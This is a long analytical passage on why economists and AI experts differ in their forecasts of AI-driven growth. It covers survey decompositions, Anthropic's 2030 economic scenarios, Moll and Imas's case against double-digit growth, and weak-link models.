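An ability counted only if it was as cheap and reliable as human work, so an economist who accepts the rapid scenario can't justify a forecast of low growth by arguing that the AI is too expensive or makes too many mistakes. Respondents judged adoption for themselves, and the instructions reminded them that regulation, social norms and technical integration could delay it.

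Respondents then forecast growth and other economic outcomes, both overall and for each of the three scenarios. The growth rates below are medians, in percent a year, and the probabilities are averages.

| Group | Probability of slow / moderate / rapid progress | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, if rapid | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6 / 47.4 / 14.0 percent | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
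| AI experts | 38.1 / 45.9 / 16.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 45.0 / 42.4 / 12.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 40.8 / 41.0 / 18.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same probabilities for AI progress. They differed by only two percentage points on rapid progress, and economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress, so they were not dismissing the technology. But the two groups' forecasts of economic growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress differed by 1.8 percentage points.

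### What deference would change

The scenario-weighted sum can be used to estimate how economists' growth forecasts would change if they adopted AI experts' scenario probabilities. For 2045–49, the median economist expected growth of 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 percent under slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the median AI expert expected 2.6, 4.0 and 5.3 percent. The table combines each group's growth rates with its own probabilities and with the other group's.

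| Whose probabilities | Whose growth rates | Expected growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Economists | 2.59 percent |
| AI experts | Economists | 2.61 |
| Economists | AI experts | 3.64 |
| AI experts | AI experts | 3.68 |

Economists' growth forecast would rise by 0.02 percentage points if they adopted the AI experts' probabilities, and by 1.05 points if they adopted the AI experts' growth rates instead. These figures are approximate because they mix average probabilities with median growth rates, and the AI experts' own overall forecast was only 3.0 percent. But the difference between the two increases is far too large to be explained by the approximation.

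At the median rates, an economist who was certain of rapid progress would still expect growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. The American economy would then be about 25 percent larger by 2050 than under the economists' overall forecast. That is a large gain, but growth was around 4 percent a year between 1951 and 1973. In GATE, by contrast, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI automates 30 percent of tasks.

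Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that rapid progress could itself damage growth if many people left the workforce or society became unstable. AI researchers have no special knowledge of most of these factors, although chips and energy are partial exceptions.

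In February 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, answered a shortened version of the survey. The respondents included 54 economists and, unlike in the main survey, 51 computer scientists. The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, twice the median in the main survey. Yet their median growth forecast for 2025–29 was the same as the main survey's, 2.5 percent, and their median for 2045–49 was half a percentage point higher than the main survey's.

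The median computer scientist on the panel put the probability of rapid progress at 15 percent, so economists who deferred to the computer scientists would have slightly lowered their own estimates. The two groups differed much more about how such AI would affect the economy. The median computer scientist expected growth of 5.5 percent in the late 2040s if progress was rapid, while the median economist expected 4.0 percent.

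AI experts also disagree with one another. In the main survey, a quarter of them expected growth of at least 10 percent in 2045–49 if progress is rapid, and another quarter expected 3.1 percent or less. The middle half of economists gave answers between 3.0 and 4.5 percent. Someone deferring to AI experts about growth would therefore have to choose between some who agree with most economists and others who expect growth three times as fast.

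Economists and AI experts disagreed less about jobs than Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years would suggest. Under rapid AI progress, economists expected 6 percent unemployment in 2050 and AI experts expected 8 percent. The share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6 percent in 2025, and economists expected it to fall to 55 percent and AI experts to 54 percent. AI experts expected faster growth than economists did but a lower median household income, $95,000 a year compared with $100,000. They seem to expect owners of capital to receive more of the gains, which is again a view about the economy.

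### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from beliefs about AI and how much from beliefs about the economy. They used *variance*, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Its advantage is that a total variance divides exactly into parts that add up to 100 percent. For GDP growth the calculation has four steps:

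1. *Fit a curve to each person's answers.* Respondents gave a middle forecast, a low one that they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high one that it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. They did this for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress. A bell curve fitted to each set of three numbers describes what the person believes.
2. *Work out the remaining case.* If *p* is the person's probability of rapid progress, then overall growth = *p* × growth if rapid + (1 − *p*) × growth otherwise. Solving this for the last term gives the person's expected growth under slow or moderate progress, treated as one scenario. A similar equation gives the variance.
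3. *Pool the forecasts.* Imagine drawing a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. Economists who think a scenario likely have a greater chance of selection for it. Repeating this many times produces a spread of growth rates with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.5 percentage points for 2025–29.
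4. *Divide the variance.* Growth rates in the pool differ for the four reasons in the next table.

| Source of variation among economists | Share for 2025–29 | Share for 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what growth would be in a given scenario | 78.7 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Economists disagree about growth in a given scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9 | 5.0 |
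| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In symbols, let *Y* be growth, *R* whether progress is rapid, and *I* the economist drawn. E is an average and V a variance, and the four terms follow the order of the table:

V[*Y*] = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + V(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

About four-fifths of the variance is each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed. Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4 percent of the variance for 2025–29. Of that disagreement, 98 percent is about the economic effects of a given level of AI and 2 percent is about how capable AI will be.

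Karger and colleagues therefore reject Cunningham's claim. Their other outcomes show the same pattern. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about economic effects accounts for 39.7 percent of the variance and disagreement about AI for 0.2 percent. For growth in 2045–49, the corresponding shares are 26.3 and 0.3 percent when economists are pooled with AI experts, which is closer to the dispute Cunningham described.

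The method doesn't guarantee this result, as the paper's two-person example shows. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if not. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if not. Disagreement about AI accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about economic effects for 3 percent, so Cunningham would have been right about these two forecasters.

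### Why the share for AI is so small

The economists disagreed about how fast AI will progress. Half of them gave slow progress a probability between 17 and 60 percent, and the other half gave answers outside that range. Their disagreement about rapid progress has little effect on growth forecasts because they expected rapid progress to raise growth only slightly.

As a rough check, the published shares imply that economists expected growth in 2025–29 to be about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. Their probabilities of rapid progress typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points, which changes expected growth by about 0.08 percentage points. Disagreement about growth within a scenario was much larger, typically about 0.6 points.

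Suppose instead that all the economists expected 20 percent growth from rapid progress and 2.5 percent otherwise, but kept their present probabilities of rapid progress. Their disagreement about AI would then typically move the forecast by about 1.4 points, more than twice the 0.6 points from disagreement about economic effects. So Cunningham's explanation works for people who accept that very capable AI would cause explosive growth. Most economists in the survey don't accept that claim about economics.

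Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario also understates how much of the disagreement is about AI. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress disagree about AI, but the calculation counts any resulting difference in growth as a disagreement about economics. Correcting this would probably change little, because the median economist expected growth of 2.0 percent in 2025–29 under slow progress and 2.6 percent under moderate. Given how widely the probabilities varied, the correction might move one or two of the 16.1 percentage points from economics to AI, with around nine-tenths of the disagreement still about economics.

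Some respondents gave inconsistent answers. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 50 percent chance and expect 6 percent growth if it happens, but be nearly certain that overall growth will be between 2 and 4 percent. Step 2 of the calculation then produces a negative variance, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues dropped these answers. They report in the text that this affected 11 to 21 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, but the table in their appendix shows about 6 to 16 percent. For growth, the table shows 7 percent for 2025–29 and 16 percent for 2045–49. Among the general public, the share was around 40 percent for both periods.

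Dropping the economists who failed this test may have tilted the result slightly. Those most likely to fail it think rapid progress is likely and expect it to have large effects, and their growth forecasts depend most on their beliefs about AI. But only 7 percent of economists are missing for 2025–29, too few to easily overturn a ratio of about 50 to one.

### Can the survey's answers be trusted?

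The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 121 of them, or 2.5 percent, were in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Giving more weight to under-represented regions and levels of experience lowered the growth forecasts a little. But no weighting can correct for an unusual interest in AI, which probably made some people more willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

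LEAP recruited its economists separately, and 79 percent of them were professors. Their growth forecasts under rapid progress were within half a percentage point of those in the main survey. An unusual sample is therefore less likely to explain the modest forecasts, but both groups answered similar questions, which could have skewed their forecasts in the same way.

Respondents saw historical data on screen as they made their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept people too close to past growth rates. If so, every group's forecasts under rapid progress are too low, and the survey understates how much people disagree. Showing the data is good practice for ordinary forecasts, where past growth is usually the best guide. It is less suitable for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, because no past economy had such AI.

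The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap affects the variance shares but not the survey's medians. A forecast of 30 percent growth under rapid progress counts the same as a forecast of 10 percent. This hides part of the disagreement about economic effects, but it also narrows the difference between scenarios, which makes disagreement about AI seem less important. The shares therefore describe disagreement between forecasts of 2 and 6 percent growth much better than disagreement between forecasts of 2 and 30 percent.

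Respondents may also not have taken the rapid scenario literally. In their written explanations, those who departed from it mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues argue that because people departed from it in the same way, different readings can't explain much of the disagreement. That is reasonable for the variance calculation, but a shared departure could still affect the growth forecasts. If most economists assumed less capable robots than the scenario describes, their 3.5 percent forecast is for a weaker technology.

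The dates cause a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, before the rapid scenario has fully arrived. Even someone who expects explosive growth from such AI could give a low number for those years. To forecast growth for 2045 to 2049, respondents had to imagine fifteen more years of AI development that no scenario specified. Two people who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, which would appear in the survey as a disagreement about economics.

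This is probably the best defence of Cunningham's claim. The leader of an AI lab who expects superintelligence by 2035 may be thinking of AI far more capable than the rapid scenario describes, and Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs. A later survey could test this defence by describing the AI of the 2040s as well, and by asking respondents to forecast growth in the years just after each ability arrives.

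Some economists have answered the question without a survey. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth for a decade or two. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that capabilities are already exploding and still suggest economic growth of 4 to 5 percent. These three economists can't have misread the researchers' scenarios, and they disagree with the insiders about AI's effect on the economy.

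### When the two sides argue

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts had months to persuade one another. For one question, they estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially said 5 percent, and the median AI expert said 25 percent.

To encourage agreement, the organisers also rewarded people who correctly predicted the other group's forecasts, which required them to understand its reasoning. By the end, the superforecasters had dropped to 2.5 percent and the AI experts were still at 25 percent, according to Asterisk Magazine. The ratio between the two groups' probabilities had doubled, from five to ten.

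This question doesn't separate the two types of belief. Someone could answer 2.5 percent because they think AI will never be capable enough, or because they think even very capable AI wouldn't make the world economy grow that fast. The result therefore supports neither Cunningham nor Karger and colleagues. It does show that the superforecasters didn't defer to the experts, even though the organisers told them who the experts were and paid them for accuracy on many of the questions.

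Participants may have spent too little time on AI among dozens of other topics, so the institute then ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Twenty-two people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on the subject over two months. They had to summarise the other side's main arguments until that side accepted the summary as accurate. Their forecasts still didn't converge, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

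One explanation, from an essay in Asterisk Magazine, is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right not to change their minds much. The essay's author appears to be the economist Matt Clancy. The author says he is a sceptic who took part in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth, and Clancy describes himself as the sceptic in that debate, against Tamay Besiroglu, in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*

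Clancy's example of a weak argument is Jones and Tonetti's growth model. Growth in the model passes 20 percent a year and keeps accelerating under some assumptions, but stays roughly as it is now under others. A reader who already expects explosive growth can accept the first set of assumptions, and a sceptic can accept the second. The model is useful for working out what each assumption implies, but it gives neither reader much reason to change their mind.

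Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how two people can hear the same evidence and stay far apart:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false

The AI expert's 25 percent probability of explosive growth means odds of 1 to 3, and the superforecaster's 2.5 percent means odds of 1 to 39. Suppose both hear an argument that they would be twice as likely (an invented figure) to hear if explosive growth were coming as if it weren't. The AI expert moves from 25 to 40 percent, but the superforecaster moves only from 2.5 to about 5 percent. To bring the superforecaster up to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth were coming, and few arguments about a future economy are that strong.

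According to Clancy, people's starting probabilities come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of which is directly about AI. Economists have spent years with data in which growth stays near 2 percent through a series of major inventions, while AI researchers have seen several supposed limits on AI disappear. Clancy admits that his explanation is partly circular, because he measures the strength of an argument by whether it changes minds. It also leaves out other possible causes, such as pride or reluctance to abandon a view that colleagues share. But it explains the adversarial collaboration better than misunderstanding does, because people can fully understand an argument and still find it too weak to change their minds.

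If Clancy is right, economists may have good reason to keep their own growth forecasts, because they have independent evidence about how economies respond to technology that AI research doesn't replace. But they have much less evidence of their own about AI capability, so the same reasoning doesn't justify ignoring AI researchers on that subject.

Participants in the debate have made some concessions. In Asterisk Magazine's *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy grants that growth has sometimes accelerated and occasionally reached double digits, so it could happen again, though he notes that a sudden influx of intelligence wasn't the usual cause. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two of the best-known advocates of explosive growth, were close to undecided on the economic half of the question. Karger and colleagues report that the two put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50 percent, even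 if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Stronger evidence could still bring the sides together. AI Frontiers is more hopeful about this than Clancy and traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. GDP may be slow to provide such evidence. The median economist expects growth to average 2.0 percent in 2025–29 if AI progress is slow and 3.3 percent if it is rapid, but ordinary recessions and booms can easily move a five-year average by that much. Both sides could keep their views if growth averaged 2.7 percent.

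## Anthropic's economic scenarios and the case against double-digit growth

In September 2026 two groups of economists published work on what fast AI progress would do to growth, and neither tried to predict how fast AI would progress. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues at Anthropic built a model of the American economy up to 2030 in which the user chooses how fast AI improves. Ben Moll and Alex Imas accepted the technologists' forecasts of AI capability and argued that growth would probably still stay in single digits.

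AI laboratories employ economists in both groups. Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). Moll is a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics. Cunningham's division of forecasters into AI insiders and economists therefore no longer fits some people in the debate.

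### From automated tasks to wages

Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of them. Everyone else does work that AI can't do in the model, such as wiring houses. The calculation runs in five steps, shown here with the numbers from the middle scenario:

1. *Use.* By 2030 AI can help with or take over 30 percent of all the tasks people do, and firms use it for 40 percent of those. AI is therefore involved in 12 percent of tasks (0.30 × 0.40).
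2. *Productivity.* Productivity on those tasks rises by 57 percent, which is 0.45 as a natural logarithm. Labour earns 60 percent of national income, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent. This is Hulten's theorem again, the rule Acemoglu used.
3. *Income.* Three-quarters of the tasks done with AI no longer need a worker. The wages for those tasks go to the owners of machines and software, although one new human task appears for every four that AI takes over.
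4. *Investment.* Demand for machines raises the return on capital, and the higher return attracts investment. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI, so GDP rises by 8.3 percent, far more than productivity does.
5. *Jobs.* Cognitive employment shrinks and other employment grows. Displaced workers need time to find jobs outside their old field, and cognitive wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed in the meantime.

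The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls furthest in the extreme scenario. In that scenario, AI does 30 percent of all tasks, nine-tenths of them without a worker, so people lose tasks that earned 27 percent of all wages, or 16 percent of GDP. Automation also makes those tasks cheaper, so they then account for only about 11 percent of GDP. That would leave labour with 49 percent of income, but the return on capital also rises because investment can't keep up with demand, which lowers labour's share to 45 percent.

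### The three scenarios

The first five rows of the table are the choices the economists made, and the rest are results. All figures are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
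| AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth (2 percent without AI) | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
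| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total labour income is nearly the same as it would be without AI, so owners of capital receive almost all of the extra GDP. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could offset cognitive workers' losses by transferring them about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what it spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

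The modest scenario's inputs give a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent (0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30), the same as Acemoglu's estimate, though he spread the gain over ten years. Unemployment reaches the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei warned of only in the scenario that his company's economists call extreme.

The user therefore sets the pace of AI, whereas GATE calculates it from investment. If AI researchers persuaded the economists that AI will be able to do all cognitive work by 2030, and nothing else in the substantial scenario changed, the first row would rise from 30 to 62 percent and the productivity gain from about 3.2 to 6.7 percent. But if firms then used AI for only 20 percent of what it could do, instead of 40, the gain would fall to 3.4 percent, close to the original figure, because the model multiplies capability by use.

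Even with the AI held fixed, two economic assumptions greatly change what happens to workers. One is how readily investors supply capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but it would be 9.2 percent lower if capital were scarce and 30.1 percent higher if it were unlimited. The other is how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages were fully flexible, they would fall by 42 percent, with hardly any extra unemployment. If they were very rigid, they would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be out of work. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between and acknowledge that economists don't agree on it. The headline figure of one in five unemployed is therefore much less certain than it might appear from the rest of the extreme scenario.

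The model probably understates AI's effect on research. In it, AI increases research only by enlarging the economy and therefore the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent above its normal path by 2030. Korinek also helped write the model in which automated research makes growth infinite within six years. Korinek and colleagues describe their own figure as likely a lower bound, and they stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

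### Who chose the scenarios, and how likely they are

The five economists chose the 2030 values. For the share of tasks that AI can affect, they took points from the low end, the middle and near the high end of the exposure ratings that OpenAI's researchers produced in 2023. The extreme scenario's 50 percent is thus close to what raters already thought possible for software built on that year's language models. No AI researcher supplied a capability forecast for 2030. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the website where readers can set the values themselves, describes the extreme scenario as likely to require AI that improves itself. Self-improvement would presumably matter for the other values, since AI in that scenario mostly works alone and more than doubles productivity.

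Anthropic doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) confirms that Anthropic isn't saying which one is more likely, and Peter McCrory, one of the economists, told Axios for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that they are "not predetermined". Anyone who needs a single number has to supply the probabilities. To take two invented examples, a reader who gives the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent should expect AI to raise GDP by 7.4 percent, and one who gives them 80, 18 and 2 percent should expect 3.4 percent. Readers may also assume that the middle scenario is the forecast because it is in the middle.

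Jones helped publish a scenario with 15 percent growth, but he doesn't seem to expect an outcome that extreme. In an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which appeared in Chinese translation as Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, he argues that tasks people still do will slow AI's effect on growth for decades. His salary from Anthropic can't explain the article's caution about growth, because the company first approached him when it was already in proof. He became a paid employee, on leave from Stanford, on 30 June 2026.

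In August 2026, Anthropic asked a representative sample of 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business without employees. Thirty-nine percent expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40 percent thought it would never make one.

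The typical respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, a level of capability between the substantial and extreme scenarios. But they expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of what it could do, with a worker still involved in half of that use. Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model and got a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and only 3,259 of them answered all the questions needed for the calculation. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on a task suited to it. The survey is good evidence of what the public expects, but it is not evidence that any scenario is more likely.

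A laboratory that publishes such work has one clear advantage in its data. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of how people use Claude that AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026. Using Census Bureau surveys of firms as well, they conclude that people use AI for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. They also treat the company's data with some scepticism. An estimate from conversations with Claude implied that AI makes people about five times as productive on a task, but the scenarios start from gains of only 35 to 57 percent, in line with field trials.

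GDP rises in all three of Anthropic's scenarios. Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* criticizes them for leaving out the collapse of an AI investment bubble or a catastrophe, although Anthropic's alignment science lead puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic plans to use the model to shape its policy proposals. In an earlier policy paper, it described the central challenge as sharing the gains rather than stimulating growth, and a model in which AI always produces gains is unlikely to give it reason to reconsider.

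Publishing the equations makes up for some of this, as it did for DICE. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu, Cunningham and Moll, commented on a draft, and Anthropic lists the unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

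Finding out which scenario is closest to reality will take time. By the paper's formulas, AI would do roughly 1.9 percent of all tasks in mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. Surveys of firms could easily miss differences that small. The best measure of what AI can affect comes from Anthropic's own records.

### Moll and Imas: an explosion in capability without one in growth

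Moll and Imas call themselves "extremely bullish on AI". They argue against Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and against technologists who expect the economy to double every year in the 2030s. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline. They don't present that range as a ceiling or a forecast, and they stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

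Moll and Imas begin by noting that people find it hard to judge whether 5 percent growth is a lot. They suggest asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years and working backwards to the growth rate.

| Size of the economy after 15 years | Annual growth needed | Size after 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.7 percent | 4 times |
| 10 times today's | 16.6 percent | 100 times |

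If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, the economy must grow 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double within 15 years. The exercise helps catch careless predictions, since few people who say "15 percent" have pictured an economy a hundred times as large. But it is not evidence about AI. Doubling in 15 years sounds like a lot to people used to 2 percent growth, whose sense of what is plausible comes from an economy without advanced AI.

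Moll and Imas agree that growth theory allows an explosion. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last, because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can do the work too, that limit disappears, and a growing stock of machines can keep producing more machines. They argue that double-digit growth in practice needs five assumptions to hold at once:

1. *AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.* Offices are not enough, because building sites, hospitals and kitchens would have to change at a similar speed.
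2. *People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.* Suppose output of automated goods grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. GDP grows by 16 percent if automated goods make up half of spending, but by only 4.8 percent once they make up a tenth. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where customers value the person who provides the service.
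3. *Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.* Suppose machines do all the work, every $100 of machines produces $50 a year, and 5 percent of them wear out. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows by 5 percent a year, and one that invests 40 percent grows by 15 percent. In a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, growth is 11.7 or 2.2 percent depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*.
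4. *AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.* This is probably the least important of the five, because attacks that cost a constant share of output make the economy smaller without slowing its growth. The damage would have to keep increasing.
5. *AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.*

Double-digit growth looks improbable if it requires all five conditions. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But they are not independent, because AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate other work quickly, and investors would then have more reason to pay for it.

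Moll has also bet on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll will pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill will pay Moll $10,000. Others have joined on both sides, with $60,000 staked on fast growth and $240,000 against it, but Imas has not.

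At those odds, the bet is fair if fast growth has a 20 percent chance. Moll would expect to profit even if he put the chance at 15 percent, which is higher than "extremely unlikely" suggests. He would also win if growth reached 12 percent every year, even though that would refute the article. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, he would lose the bet around the start of 2030. That scenario's growth figure of 15.4 percent is a change in logarithms, equivalent to a rise of about 16.6 percent in GDP and only slightly less in GDP per person.

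### Weak links

The most developed economic reason to expect slow growth comes from Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the weak-link model in which output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040. A two-task example shows how weak links limit growth. Suppose a house takes 1,000 hours of design and 1,000 hours of construction. AI doubles the speed of design every year, while construction gets only 2 percent faster, and workers can move freely between the two. After ten years, design takes about one hour and construction takes 820. The builder then completes 2.4 times as many houses as at the start, compared with 1.2 times if both tasks had improved by 2 percent a year. The table shows how fast output grows in this example and in one where design starts as only a tenth of the work.

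| Year | Growth in output, design half of the work | Growth in output, design a tenth of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.1 percent | 7.3 percent |
| 2 | 22.2 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 3 | 13.5 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 5 | 5.3 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 10 | 2.1 percent | 2.0 percent |

Design keeps doubling in speed, but growth returns to the pace of construction in both cases. Growth can accelerate again only if machines can also do the construction. Jones therefore expects weak links to delay the effect of AI but not prevent it, and he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links.

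Software development, where AI has advanced fastest, already shows something similar. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise as much as coding activity either. If writing code made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster, coding 2.8 times as fast would increase releases by about 30 percent. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and finding customers.

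The comparison is rough, because 180 percent is the top of a range and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. A count of releases also misses improvements in quality, and firms may still be reorganising around the new tools. But programmers at AI companies see the rise in coding activity every day, so the comparison still supports Moll and Imas's main explanation for high growth expectations, which is that people extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy.

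Coey objects that the Jones and Tonetti model has little in it that is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He has a point about their age. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. Coey thinks several features of AI are missing:

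- Companies can aim their research at the tasks that hold everything else back, whereas innovation in the model improves all tasks alike.
- AI can improve AI, but the model has only one stock of ideas and can't separate ideas about AI from the rest.
- AI can act as a digital worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour.
- Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to more than 40 years of data, so the AI progress of the last few years barely affects it.

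The first of these is the most damaging. In the example, construction accounts for 99.9 percent of the work on a house after ten years, so a company that automated it could earn far more than one that improved design again. A weak link therefore becomes a more attractive target the longer it lasts. Economists can answer that firms have always wanted to automate construction and have mostly failed, but those failures are weaker evidence about AI that can do engineering research. Coey admits that suggesting additions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

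Economists who agree that growth will be slow may also have reached that view less independently than it appears. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, says in its *Economics of AI* that the debate is anchored on a single growth model, which Jones created. The research part of Anthropic's model belongs to the same family.

### The reply from those who expect faster growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Their best point is that critics often name an obstacle without calculating how much it would slow growth. A bottleneck that cuts growth from 30 percent to 12 percent would still leave it in double digits. They also argue that people who expect customers to reject AI's products may be imagining AI that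 isn't very good. That argument works well against doubts about quality, but less well against Imas's claim that customers want a person however good the machine is.

The two-task example partly supports them. Weak links eventually bring growth back to 2 percent, but when AI speeds up half of the work, output first grows by more than 10 percent a year for three years. Growth over the next decade depends on how much work AI reaches and how quickly. Potlogea and Ho found growth above 20 percent in GATE with only 30 percent of tasks automated.

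Anthropic's extreme scenario counts even more directly against the claim that all five assumptions have to hold. Growth is 15 percent in a model where AI does no physical work and adds almost nothing to research, so the result doesn't depend on economy-wide automation or explosive technological progress. It does depend on investors providing a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would otherwise be, and on AI's share of all tasks rising from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years.

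Moll and Imas could reasonably argue that such rapid adoption is very unlikely, and that growth would slow again if people still did the physical work. But that argument is narrower than the one they make, and it depends mostly on how fast firms adopt AI, which cannot be determined from an AI laboratory's capability forecast or from the theory of weak links.

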